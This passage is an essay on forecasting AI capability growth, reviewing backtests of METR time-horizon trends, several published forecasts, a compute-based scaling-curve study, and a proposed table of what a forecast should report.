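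### Forecasts that missed in both directions

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports one backtest, with a cut-off at the start of September 2024. Extending the ability trend in a straight line slightly underestimated ability over the following year. The researchers chose this cut-off as the worst case because it fell just before the first reasoning models, and every model that later set a record was a reasoning model. The small error is encouraging, but an error of 0.2 units, which looks slight on their chart, corresponds to a factor of two in the time horizon. A strict test would also re-estimate the whole ability scale using only the scores available at the cut-off.

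Forecasts for 2025 tended to be too high. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) revisited arguments for very fast progress that he had found reasonable. They might have led to an 8-hour horizon by August, but GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes. He put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024. A commenter on tdo's post noted that the faster-than-exponential line in *AI 2027* reached an 80% horizon of 4 hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, and Opus 4.6's was still only 71 minutes the following February.

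In January 2026, Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Counting from Opus 4.5, the 20th percentile corresponds to a doubling time of about eight months, and the 80th to a little over four. Seven weeks later, she revised her guess to more than 100 hours, well above her earlier 80th percentile. Her reasons included Opus 4.6's results and agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler, tasks that would take a person weeks or months.

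It is unclear which forecast was better. METR's measurement of 27 hours in November is close to her original median, but its 3.6-month doubling time is faster than her 80th percentile. The two results conflict because the 27 hours were measured on a new suite, while her starting point came from the old one. Her revised forecast was for tasks like those in the old suite, on which METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Forecasters need to specify which version of the test will be used to judge a forecast, and how it will be judged if that version no longer has enough hard tasks.

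### A larger test, with mathematics as the exception

Time horizons provide few independent tests because few models set records. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested a related method on thousands of models with public weights. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-curve relating scores to the computing power used in a model's initial training, rather than directly to time. The curve estimates the score that 98% of models with a given amount of computing power stay below.

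One study divided the models into four periods between mid-2022 and March 2025, fitted the curve to one period and tested it on the next. If the curve still holds, about 98% of the newer models should score below it. On four benchmarks, the actual share was within two percentage points of that. The main exception was MATH Level 5, a set of difficult competition problems, where more of the newer models than expected beat the curve fitted to the earliest period.

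The two-point margin is less strict than it sounds. The target is for 98% of models to fall below the curve, so an error on the high side can't exceed two points. An error of two points on the low side means that twice as many models beat the curve as should have. Across all the tests, the S-curve's average error was 2.2 points, a little better than the 3.6 points for a rival method that ignored computing power and used the same limit for every model.

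Zhang and colleagues then tested about 2,400 other models, released up to March 2026. The old curves still marked the upper limit on most benchmarks, with MATH Level 5 again the main exception. In a separate fit, the attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) rose over the whole period from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge.

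Mathematics is also the area where new training methods most changed what a model of a given size could do. Neither a curve based on computing power nor a straight line through past abilities accounts for such changes. A backtest over a period without new methods will therefore underestimate the errors to expect when one appears. Zhang and colleagues also tested the curves only within the range of computing power used to fit them, but forecasts about the best models usually go beyond that range.

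### What a forecast should report

Readers should be able to see which parts of a forecast come from data. The table shows the necessary entries for a six-month forecast from November 2026.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Measure | 50% time horizon of the best public model, on METR's November 2026 tasks that a program can mark |
| Range with data | Up to 27 hours |
| Growth curve and ceiling | Exponential, doubling every 3.6 months, no ceiling |
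| Forecast for May 2027 | 86 hours |
| Rival fits | 49 hours with a seven-month doubling time; 64 hours on an S-curve with a 100-hour ceiling; 90 hours if each doubling is 10% shorter |
| Backtest error | Outcomes about twice the forecast for the seven-month line; none yet for the 3.6-month line |
| Assumptions dominate after | Early July 2027 |

The last entry is the date when the rival curves differ by more than the method's usual error. After m months, the ratio between the two exponentials is

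2^(m/3.6 − m/7)

which reaches 2 after 7.4 months. Before then, an error of the size found in the backtest could be larger than the difference between the curves. After that, the forecast depends mainly on which curve the forecaster chose. If better measurements cut the usual error to a factor of 1.5, the date would move forward to early April, because the choice of curve would start to matter sooner.

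The forecast should also give the interval around its starting point. ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in human times widens the confidence intervals of horizons by 14%. That is small compared with how much the growth curves differ after two years, but it applies from the first day. An 86-hour forecast is also far beyond the range with data, so METR will need longer tasks by May 2027 to test it.
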